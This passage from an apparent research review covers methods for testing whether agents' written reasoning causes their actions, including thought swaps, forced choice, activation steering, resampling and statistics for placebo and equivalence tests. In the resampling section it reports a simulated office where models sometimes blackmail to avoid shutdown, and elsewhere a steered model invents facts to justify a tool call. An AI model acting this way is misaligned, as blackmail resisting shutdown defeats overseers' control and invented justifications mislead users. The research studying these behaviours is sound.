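One edited example shows why. The researchers had changed a line to read "alpha.log: unlocked", but the text went on to say not to touch alpha.log and that the only unlocked file was the report. The agent locked the report and left alpha.log alone, so its command matched the conclusion of the contradictory text. The edit also left some of the original facts in place because it missed some statements, such as those that used "it" or named several files at once. A researcher who changes one fact in a long thought and sees no effect should check whether the plan still points to the original action.

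### A driving model that copies its own conclusion

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, made a similar replacement in a driving model at the car company Li Auto. Each test case in their navigation task is a single decision. The model receives a camera image from an underground car park and an instruction, such as to find the exit. It describes the scene, reasons about signs and arrows, and then gives a direction. It learned to reason before acting through fine-tuning on about 175,000 examples with written reasoning in this format, rather than through a prompt.

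The experiment kept the image, the instruction and the weights the same and replaced the reasoning in two ways. The first replacement was the same passage for every image, which described a right-turn exit sign and concluded "turn right". The second was the model's own reasoning with only the direction words changed, so a correct description of a left-turn sign could end with a decision to turn right. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

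| Reasoning before the decision | Navigation F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14 |
| The same wrong passage every time | 11.84 |
| The model's own, with directions changed | 16.80 |
| None, in a version fine-tuned without reasoning | 73.49 |

Changing a few words had almost no effect in the file-lock task but severely hurt performance in the driving task. The file-lock edits reversed the stated facts and left the conclusion alone, while the driving edits changed the conclusion, which probably explains the difference. Both results are consistent with an agent that acts on the decision at the end of its reasoning and relies less on the argument for it.

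The second replacement does not rule out simple copying of direction words, because the words Lin and colleagues changed are the ones the model would copy. They argue that it does rule out copying, since the rest of the text still described the scene correctly, but a model that repeated the last direction in its reasoning would fail in the same way. To rule out copying, they would need to change the description of the sign and remove the stated decision, then see whether the model drew the new conclusion.

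Wrong reasoning increased error much less when the same model had to produce a path toward a target on an open road. The average distance between the predicted and correct paths rose from 1.83 meters to 2.00 with the fixed passage and to 1.88 with changed directions. Reasoning such as "steer toward the right-front" doesn't specify the points on a path, so the model presumably had to take them mostly from the image. Some of the reasoning also contained no direction words to change.

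In the last row of the navigation table, the model's decisions depended heavily on its reasoning, yet a version without reasoning did slightly better. This row matters most for the question of why reasoning helps, because it shows that a model can rely on text that gives it no advantage. The result also depends on the quality of the reasoning, since fine-tuning on shorter, better-organized reasoning raised the score to 73.85%, just above that of the version without reasoning.

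### Repairing a robot's instructions

Replacing correct reasoning with wrong reasoning tests only whether bad reasoning does harm. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether good reasoning could repair a mistake. The study used DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that controls a simulated arm. It had likewise learned in training to write reasoning before it moves, and it writes new reasoning every ten simulation steps. The researchers corrupted this reasoning by consistently replacing object names, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

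| Instruction | Reasoning | Success on the original task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects replaced | 76.5 |
| Corrupted | The model's own, based on the corrupted instruction | 11.5 |
| Corrupted | What the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3 |

Each row covers 600 episodes across ten tasks. Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the success lost to the corrupted instruction and improved success on all ten tasks. The researchers had specified this comparison in advance and predicted that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate, but the robot remained 38 points below that rate. Evidently, both the instruction and the reasoning influenced the robot.

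All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the image which one to do. Once the researchers had corrupted the instruction, the inserted reasoning was the only text that named the right goal, so it worked much like supplied guidance, giving the robot information it could not get elsewhere. Its effect also combines two changes, because the researchers removed wrong reasoning and added correct reasoning. Pairing the corrupted instruction with an empty thought would separate the two.

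### Altered reasoning in agents that use tools

An agent that searches for documents or calls a database often finishes with an answer instead of a physical action. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes holding the agent's evidence fixed and comparing its final answers with visible reasoning, with no reasoning, and with reasoning that the researchers have altered. The outcome is groundedness, meaning whether the evidence supports the answer. The method is useful, but the abstract gives no results to compare with those from the file-lock task.

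Groundedness is a better outcome than a simple change in the answer, because an agent might reword its answer while still relying on the same evidence. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a related method that changes one step of an agent's reasoning and measures how far the final answer moves:

φ = 1 − S(a, a′)

where a is the original answer, a′ is the answer after the change, and S is how similar they are in meaning. A score near 0 means that the change had almost no effect. The score doesn't show whether the new answer is better or worse, so an agent that sensibly corrects a false step would get the same low score as one that never used the step.

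### What a swap proves

A successful swap proves that the action depends on the text the researcher supplied. The file-lock experiments show this well for Qwen3-8B, because the two copies of each history differed in a single fact and the agent's behavior followed the reasoning. They also link that dependence to better performance, since the same model broke the rule far less often with its own reasoning than with filler or borrowed reasoning.

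If a model follows reasoning that a researcher has substituted for its own, that does not prove the original reasoning records how the model reached its decision. The model could have chosen an action before it started writing, then produced reasoning to fit. It might still follow the replacement because it has learned to give a command that agrees with the text before it.

The test that edited the lock statements has a similar limit. The researchers changed the statements after the model had finished its plan, so the test shows only how the model used the completed text. Changing the facts at that point made almost no difference, but they could still have been essential while the model was working out the plan. Testing this would require changing a fact partway through the reasoning and letting the model write the rest.

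The driving model came to depend on written reasoning that the task did not require. The version without written reasoning chose directions from the image and the instruction at least as well as the version with it. But once the model had learned to write reasoning first, a false conclusion in that text was enough to make it turn the wrong way.

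## Finding when the action is settled

An agent may follow the reasoning in front of it and still have chosen its command before writing most of that reasoning. Swapping whole thoughts, as in the file-lock task, can't detect this, because the agent reads the new thought only once it is complete. Researchers therefore also look for when the agent's choice settles. In one grid world, the choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In another study, researchers could usually predict, before a model had written a word, whether it would call a tool.

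These results limit what the content of reasoning can explain. If an agent would have made the same move without any reasoning, the text it wrote can't be why the move was good. But inserting a single sentence was often enough to change even a predictable choice.

### Demanding an answer early

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual method, called forced choice or forced answering. The researcher cuts off a finished piece of reasoning after some step, closes the thinking block and begins the answer, so that the model has to complete the answer immediately. Repeating this after every step gives a series of answers, A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning and Aₙ after all of it. If there are only a few possible actions, the researcher can also track the probability of each.

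The two ends of the series show how much the reasoning changed the score:

accuracy of Aₙ − accuracy of A₀ = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

Decisions on which A₀ and Aₙ agree add nothing to the gain. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that, on 67% of questions, a model trained to forecast events gave the same answer without reasoning as it usually gave with reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, so most of the changes on the other third must have canceled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

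Demanding an answer can itself affect the result. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) caution in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that it may push a model into a choice it would otherwise have kept considering. In *OS-Pruner* (2026), models cut off very early continued reasoning inside the answer. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) avoids this in one version by starting the reply with "Answer:" and taking only the first option letter.

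### A key, a locked door and four moves

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies forced choice to an agent on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent must collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. It runs on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. At each turn, the prompt shows the model the whole grid and whether it has the key, but none of its earlier moves. The model writes its reasoning, a median of 1,480 tokens, and then moves left, right, up or down.

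The researchers forced a choice at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions. They treated the move as settled at the earliest point k after which the preferred move, â, never changed:

k* = the smallest k for which âⱼ = âₖ at every later point j

The median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens left. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.34 before any reasoning, 0.35 over the first tenth and 0.92 over the final quarter. Picking at random would give 0.25, so the agent started with only a slight leaning, and much of that was a general preference for going right. The eventual move started at 0.66 when the agent went right, but at only 0.14 when it went up or down.

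The probability rose almost identically in an analysis limited to points before the reasoning first mentioned a candidate move, so the agent was not just repeating a move it had already named. In 753 decisions, the reasoning clearly stated the final choice. The forced choice had settled before that statement in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

However, the settling point can be identified only in hindsight. The agent changed its preferred move six times on average before settling. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference had an 8.9% chance of changing again. Stopping the reasoning halfway through every decision would therefore have changed some of the agent's moves.

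In a subset of 46 decisions, the researchers counted 682 changes of preference. The agent switched to a move on the shortest route in 182 of these changes and away from one in 161, for a net improvement of 21.

The researchers also asked the model simple questions at each point, such as whether there was a wall to its left. An answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 14 of the 682 cases, so corrected mistakes about its immediate surroundings rarely explain why the agent changed its mind. It may have been working out a route, which the questions did not cover. In three decisions from another test, the model correctly reported a wall and moved into it anyway.

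### Borrowed reasoning and one added sentence

The researchers next tested whether different text would change the agent's choice. They combined the grid from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the average probability was 0.60 to 0.67 for the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the agent had originally made on that grid.

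The result for the shortest excerpts is puzzling. In ordinary runs, the eventual move had a probability of only about 0.35 after the first tenth of the reasoning, yet here the donor's move had a probability of about 0.60, even with the wrong grid. The donor runs may have involved unusually clear-cut decisions. With the longest excerpts, the agent chose the donor's move in 68.9% of mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% when the grid and reasoning matched, which suggests that the grid still had some influence but the text had more.

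In a second test, the researchers added one sentence to the agent's reasoning, stating that, on another look at the grid, the correct move was the one the agent currently ranked second. The table covers 201 cases in which the agent went on to make a different move.

| Probability of the eventual move before the sentence | Switched to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
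| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mainly from the sentence's content rather than from the presence of extra text.

But the sentence also gave the agent an answer just before the researchers asked for one. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given a finished chain of reasoning tend to adopt whatever answer it states, even though the intermediate steps mattered while the model was writing them. The grid-world agent also had no chance to continue reasoning. With another hundred tokens, it might have checked the grid and rejected the false claim. The test shows how easily text can change the agent's preference at that point, but not how often it would change the final move.

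### Editing the model's internal state

Researchers can also intervene without changing the text. For each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a second, fixed list of numbers to the activations to make a particular action more likely.

In the grid world, steering the agent by editing the activations of the last twelve reasoning tokens produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing the entire state of those tokens with the state from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Yet activations from the same twelve tokens predicted fairly well how decided the agent was, so being able to read something from activations doesn't mean that editing them will control the action.

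The comparison between text and activations was uneven because the inserted sentence named a move outright, while the edits covered only a dozen tokens and left hundreds of others for the model to read. Text also affects a model only through its activations, so the weak result means the researchers did not find an effective edit, not that the internal state is unimportant.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a similar difference in games where models chose actions without writing reasoning. In simple two-action games, steering a model's internal estimate of its opponent's strategy moved its play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt affected the model's play more strongly, but did not reliably earn it more points.

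### Predicting a tool call before any reasoning

Steering was much more effective in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool use. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received a request and a list of tools and had to decide whether to call one. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the decision from the model's activations.

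Just before the reasoning began, the probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and then recovered. It predicted the same decision at the start and the end more than 80% of the time.

An accurate prediction doesn't prove that the model had already decided. One of the benchmarks mixed requests that the available tools could handle with requests they couldn't. The probe may have detected whether a tool suited the request, which would predict the decision even if the model hadn't made it yet.

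The researchers therefore tried to change the decision. They subtracted the average activations before responses without a tool call from the average before responses with one, and added or subtracted the resulting pattern, v, at strength α:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed at the highest strength, with 100 test cases for each figure.

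| Model and benchmark | Stopped calling a tool | Started calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Same, with reasoning switched off | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, Berkeley leaderboard | 26 | 53 |
| Same, with reasoning switched off | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, Berkeley leaderboard | 58 | 79 |

A pattern taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all.

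The models often wrote reasons for the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it described the same problem, but then presented the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. On When2Call, two other language models classified the tool calls that Qwen made only with steering. They agreed on 58 calls and labeled 53 of those as supported by facts or intentions that Qwen had invented.

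Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as reasoning that justifies a decision already made. But they applied the steering throughout the reasoning, not just before it, so the steering could have produced bad reasoning that then led to the tool call. Qwen's results support this, since the same steering changed fewer decisions when the model wrote no reasoning. However, the steering also had fewer tokens to act on in that case. A clearer test would give the steered reasoning to an unsteered model. If that model also called the tool, the reasoning would be part of the cause.

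### Easy and hard questions

How early a model settles on an answer depends partly on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and forced answers with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, DeepSeek-R1 often had its answer well before the monitor could find one in the text. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident from the start, but the model went through all four options three times.

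On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers began near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe improved than the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so even on the harder questions, that model may have done much of its reasoning after it had an answer.

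Scalena and colleagues looked for the sentence that most increased a model's confidence in its answer. Across four sets of math, logic and science questions, this sentence typically came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that its position depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the question.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Scalena and colleagues left out every question the model got right without reasoning, which removed many of the easy cases behind the MMLU result. If longer reasoning indicates a harder decision, the grid-world results are also consistent with harder decisions settling later. The median settling point was 32% for the shortest quarter of the reasoning texts and 60% for the longest.

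Scalena and colleagues also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. With a fifth of the numbers altered, the answer stayed the same 61% of the time when the changes came before or in the decisive sentence, and 95% when they came after it. This suggests that the answer depended mostly on the earlier reasoning. But when the changes came later, the model could still read the original earlier reasoning, which may have stated the answer.

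An answer that settles early can still be wrong. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that 65% to 67% of the reasoning for correct answers came after the answer was fixed, compared with 59% for wrong answers. The model did not correct those wrong answers in the remaining text.

### Removing a sentence and generating the rest again

One objection to using inserted sentences or borrowed reasoning is that the model would never have written them, so it may ignore them simply because they are out of place. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with resampling, in which the model writes the replacement itself.

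Suppose the grid-world agent writes that it needs the key before it can use the door. The researcher deletes that sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations will make the same point immediately. Others will start differently but return to the key ten sentences later, so the deletion will only have delayed the idea. Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing an idea until it stays away, and call the number of removals it survives its resilience. They then compare outcomes with and without the idea:

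effect = D_KL[p(outcome | idea never returns) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present)]

where D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is 0 if they are identical.

One experiment applied this method to a simulated office in which models sometimes resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after being removed about one to four times, and they had almost no effect on the outcome (0.001 to 0.003). Statements that set out a plan had larger effects. A motive can therefore be prominent in the reasoning but have little effect on the action.

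The same approach can insert an idea, such as a moment of doubt. The researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept one that expressed doubt. The sentence suited that point in the reasoning because the model had produced it from the preceding text. Such sentences changed the outcome much more than handwritten ones or ones borrowed from other runs, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. A handwritten edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that content doesn't matter. Resampled sentences may not have this advantage on every task, because on math problems the model ignored 32.3% of them and 9.2% of handwritten ones.

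The grid-world sentence was also handwritten, but it was very effective, probably because it named a move and the agent had to choose immediately. Macar and colleagues' sentences raised doubts or ethical concerns, and the model then went on reasoning, which gave it time to dismiss them.

Resampling could make the blackmail plan look more influential than it was, because it keeps only the runs in which the plan never returns. A run that abandons blackmail for some other reason will probably not mention the plan again, so it is likely to be kept. Judging a skill only by the runs in which the agent opened it creates the same selection problem. This matters less for the self-preservation result, where the measured effect was close to zero. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs about 100 continuations for every sentence tested.

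### How an early leaning can still change

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how an early influence can act through the reasoning text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favored B. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and put increasingly long portions of each into a prompt without the hint.

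The more of the original reasoning the new prompt contained, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had influenced the original run from the start, but the new prompt omitted it, so only the reasoning could carry that influence. Even if a probe could have predicted the answer before the original reasoning began, the reasoning would still have been part of how the model reached it.

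Early leanings can also reverse without any intervention. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines whether reasoning models take "some" to mean "some but not all". One model, EXAONE-Deep, accepted that meaning in 61.5% of cases after 128 tokens of reasoning but in only 17.9% at the end.

The content of reasoning can therefore improve an agent's score most when the agent's first leaning is wrong but still open to change. A placebo test that covers every decision will understate this effect, because it includes many moves the agent would have made anyway. A researcher could first use forced choice to find the decisions on which reasoning usually changes the action, then compare real and placebo reasoning on those. The comparison should use new runs, since some of the changes in the first set will have happened by chance.

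## Deciding whether a difference, or its absence, means anything

When Bhambri and colleagues replaced the thoughts in the worked examples with a placebo, GPT-4-0613's success rate on AlfWorld games was 10 percentage points higher than with ReAct, and Claude 3 Opus's was 27 points lower. With 60 games per prompt, chance could easily have produced the first difference, but probably not the second.

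A small experiment can also miss a real effect. A researcher who finds no difference therefore has to show that the experiment could have detected one.

### Error bars for the placebo test

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with a result. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n games, the usual approximation is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

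GPT-4-0613 solved 22 of 60 games with the placebo and 16 of 60 with ReAct, so the interval is

0.100 ± 1.96 × √(0.00387 + 0.00326) = 0.100 ± 0.165

or about −7 to +27 points. The placebo may have made this model slightly worse or much better. The table applies the same formula to two other models, and to the gap between ReAct and Act, the version without thoughts.

| Model | Games per prompt | Placebo minus ReAct | ReAct minus Act |
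|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 60 | +10 (−7 to +27) | −43 (−59 to −27) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | −27 (−44 to −10) | +13 (−4 to +31) |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | −10 (−22 to +2) | +7 (−5 to +19) |

Of the three placebo results, only Claude's has an interval that excludes zero. In the last column, the intervals for the two models that seemed to benefit from ReAct's thoughts both include zero, so the benefit may not have been real. This benefit is the denominator of the retained share, which is therefore very imprecise for these two models.

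Bhambri and colleagues published their own 95% intervals for the rewritten prompts, but not for ReAct or Act. The widths don't match their sample sizes. For GPT-4-0613 with the placebo, they give 27.2% to 46.0%, or 9.4 points either side of 36.6%. The formula for a single score is

1.96 × √(0.366 × 0.634 / n)

which comes to 9.4 points for 100 games but 12.2 points for 60. For GPT-3.5-Instruct with the placebo, they give 9.6 points either side, which again fits 100 games, whereas 134 games would give 8.3. Their WebShop intervals also fit 100 requests, although the models received either 50 or 500. The published intervals are therefore too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude on AlfWorld and too wide for the GPT-3.5 models.

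### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The placebo result for GPT-3.5-Instruct is not statistically significant, because its interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a loss of 22 points, about three times the model's apparent gain from ReAct's thoughts. The data are therefore compatible with the placebo working as well as real thoughts or far worse.

To show that two conditions are practically the same, a researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and tests whether the difference lies within it. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one checking that the difference is above −5 points and the other that it is below +5, and both must succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −5 and +5.

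This takes far more games than most agent studies use. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, an online tool for planning clinical trials, uses a formula that can be written as

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of tasks in each condition, p is the success rate and d is the margin. The figure 1.645 sets the level of each test, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing both if the true difference is zero. With a success rate of 50% and a margin of 5 points,

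n = 2 × 8.564 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,713

By the same formula, in a smaller experiment with 60 games per condition, a researcher could expect to detect only differences of about 27 points or more. With all 134 AlfWorld test games, the minimum is about 18 points.

Some textbooks give a smaller number. The formula in Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* replaces 1.282 with 0.842, which lowers it to about 1,240. But with that many tasks, each of the two tests has an 80% chance of success, so the chance of passing both is only about 60%. Penn State also warns that assuming a true difference of zero is optimistic. If the true difference were 2 points, only 3 points would remain inside the margin, and the experiment would need about 3,400 tasks per condition.

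The equivalence margin should be much smaller than the gain under study. If thoughts add 12 points, a placebo within 5 points of the full score keeps at least 7 of them. With a margin of 10 points, a placebo could lose most of the gain and still count as equivalent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested two conditions for equivalence within 5 points, but 5 points was also the smallest effect its hypothesis predicted, so passing the test did not rule that effect out.

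Researchers can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. For GPT-4-0613 with the placebo, it is 10.0 + 1.645 × 8.4, or about 24 points, which is too large to support a claim that the placebo and ReAct perform alike.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 pairs per model. Four models showed a significant difference, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points. All 12 models in the analysis passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

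### Comparing results game by game

Bhambri and colleagues tested both prompts on the same games, but the calculations so far treat the two sets of games as unrelated. Some games are easier than others with either prompt, and comparing results game by game removes much of this variation.

The precision of a paired comparison depends mainly on how often the two conditions disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for this which, with the stricter 1.282, becomes

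n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × q / d²

where q is the share of tasks that one condition solves and the other doesn't. If the conditions disagree on half the tasks, as unrelated results near 50% would, a 5-point margin still takes 1,713 tasks. If they disagree on 20%, it takes about 685, and on 10%, about 343.

GPT-3.5-Instruct solved 13 fewer games with the placebo than with ReAct. If it failed 13 games that it had solved with ReAct and solved no new ones, the paired interval would be about −15 to −5 points, which is clear evidence of harm. If it failed many more of those games but solved others, the interval could easily include zero. The paper reports only totals, so a reader can't tell which happened. Claude's result is more secure, because its paired interval would be about −49 to −4 points even in the worst case, where no game was solved under both prompts.

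Similar average scores can hide many differences on individual tasks. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 math problems. Their average scores were 0.58 points apart, but from one version to the other, 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

Zhang shows that one run per task under each condition is not enough to conclude that the change harmed the tasks that went from success to failure and helped those that went the other way. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task under both conditions, about a quarter of the tasks will go from success to failure by chance. Even with three runs per task under each condition, about 34% of the tasks will look worse under the second condition.

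Researchers can compare results task by task only if they link each task's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* had results for thousands of individual problems but had not matched them across conditions, so its equivalence test used three averages per condition. Matching them would have allowed a much stronger test without more model calls.

### What counts as one observation

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, and neither are decisions from the same episode. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on five tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. The correct analysis averages the three runs for each task in each condition, which gives five paired observations, not fifteen. Before the repeats, one condition had led by 0.054 on average, with a lead of 0.300 on a single task. That average amounts to a total of 0.27 across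 the five tasks, so the single task accounted for the whole lead.

The same applies to studies of single decisions. Chen and Chen graded 1,590 decisions from 267 AlfWorld games, or about six per game. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of decisions per game and r is the correlation between results from the same game. If r were 0.2, the 1,590 decisions would be worth only about 800 independent ones. Researchers can also resample whole games, or whole tasks as Zhang and colleagues did with their retail plans. When many runs share one memory, as in the driving experiments, the memory is the unit.

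### One run is not enough

An agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next with the same prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each agent attempted the whole set ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change which token the model picks.

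In one example, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Changing the text in a prompt can cause the same kind of divergence, so a placebo may change the result of a single game even if the content of the thought doesn't matter.

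The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If AlfWorld games varied as much from run to run, the standard deviation for 60 games would be about

1.5 × √(500/60) ≈ 4.3 points

and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Bhambri and colleagues' main AlfWorld results give one score per prompt, with no measure of variation between runs.

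More runs give a more precise average for the tasks in the benchmark, but little information about other tasks. A hundred runs of the same 134 AlfWorld games would show precisely how well an agent plays those games, but not how well it would play other games. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The two need different calculations of uncertainty.

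Official guidance on evaluating agents is still developing. NIST invited comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for testing language models and agents. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark has enough items to detect the differences they care about. It leaves agent evaluations to other documents, including NIST's, but says many of its practices also apply to agents.

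Bjarnason and colleagues give more specific advice for agents. They recommend running each task several times, calculating how many runs are needed to detect the expected effect, and also measuring the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in several attempts and the share it solves every time. One of their agents solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. Added text might make such an agent more consistent without enabling it to solve anything new.

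### Faults that look like no effect

When an agent almost always fails, removing something useful can't lower its score by much. On WebShop, GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded on 1.04% of requests with ReAct, so even a control that removed everything useful could have lowered its score by only about one percentage point. Scores this low would be similar whether or not the content of thoughts mattered, yet Bhambri and colleagues count the similarity as support for their conclusion. Likewise, when an agent nearly always succeeds, adding something useful can't raise its score by much.

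Scores of exactly zero can also make the error bars misleading. GPT-4-0314 solved none of 60 games with two mismatched examples, and the published interval runs from 0 to 0, but an agent with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 60 games about one time in 22. Zhang and colleagues' analysis also gave a zero-width interval for the MiniMax model's matched runs, which all failed. Zhang and colleagues included a model in the pooled average only if it succeeded at least 5% of the time without added text.

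Sometimes an agent makes a reasonable choice but the program can't read it. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored zero on AlfWorld with every prompt because it put explanations before its commands, or wrote about why an earlier command had failed instead of giving a new one. The researchers used the same parser, the code that reads the commands, for every model. This was consistent, but the zeros give no information about the effect of thoughts. Parsing can change scores more than the effect under study does. Singh raised one model's math score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting answers from the same output. A parser can also create a false difference if one condition leads the agent to write more text around its commands.

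A prompt that works for one model may also be unusable for another. Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction for Claude that cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. If they had given it to every model, it would have looked as if thoughts did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo. Before comparing conditions, a researcher should find a prompt for each model that lets it do the task, then use that prompt in every condition.

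Finally, making many comparisons can produce false effects or obscure real ones. The AlfWorld tables allow 63 comparisons with ReAct. If none of the changes mattered, about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The comparisons also share baselines, so if a model had an unlucky run with ReAct, every other prompt would look better for that model.

The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. For Claude's drop with the placebo, p is about 0.002, which becomes about 0.14 when multiplied by 63 and is no longer significant. If the researchers had named the placebo in advance as their main control, with one comparison for each of the five models, the corrected value would be about 0.01. Choosing the main comparison in advance can therefore keep a real effect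 from losing significance through correction for dozens of minor comparisons.

### Faults that look like an effect

An edit can lower a score because it damages the text in ways the researcher didn't intend. The garbled commands in the synonym examples are easy to spot, but contradictions are harder. In the printed example of the optimal path, the player's thought lists likely places for an apple, with the fridge first and the garbage can last. The player then plans to check them one by one, "starting with garbagecan 1", where the apple is. The researchers wanted to remove the demonstration of a search, but their edit also left a plan that doesn't follow from the list. That mismatch could explain some of the lower scores with this prompt. A useful check is to make an edit of the same size that keeps the meaning intact, as Mouseli and Moayedi did by putting words in capital letters.

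The placebo text may also have hurt performance. Claude solved 34 games with ReAct, 26 with Act and 18 with the placebo. If the placebo had only removed the benefit of the thoughts, Claude should have solved about 26. The placebo may have distracted Claude, or the eight-game difference may be due to chance, since the interval for placebo minus Act is about −30 to +4 points. Claude's 27-point drop from ReAct to the placebo is therefore good evidence that the placebo was worse than real thoughts, but it probably overstates how much the content of those thoughts contributed.

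Zhang and colleagues found no clear harm from adding shuffled words, but they point out that this does not show the words are equivalent to no added text. Their 90% interval excludes only differences larger than about 7 points, which is almost exactly the size of the benefit they found for real plans.

That benefit also depends on which models are in the average. It stays positive when any one of the four models is left out, but the interval includes zero if that model is DeepSeek or Qwen. The published 90% interval starts at 1.15 points, while a 95% interval would start at roughly zero. The plans probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the main result first suggests.

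### A checklist

For reading or running a test of this kind:

1. Check that the full method beats the version without reasoning, and by how much. Without a gain, the control has nothing to remove.
2. Find the number of separate tasks. Repeated runs and decisions from one episode do not add to it.
3. Calculate an interval for the difference between the conditions, not just for each score.
4. For a claim of no effect, look for a margin set in advance and well below the gain. If there isn't one, work out the tightest margin the data support.
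5. Use the same tasks in every condition, keep the results linked by task, and publish them.
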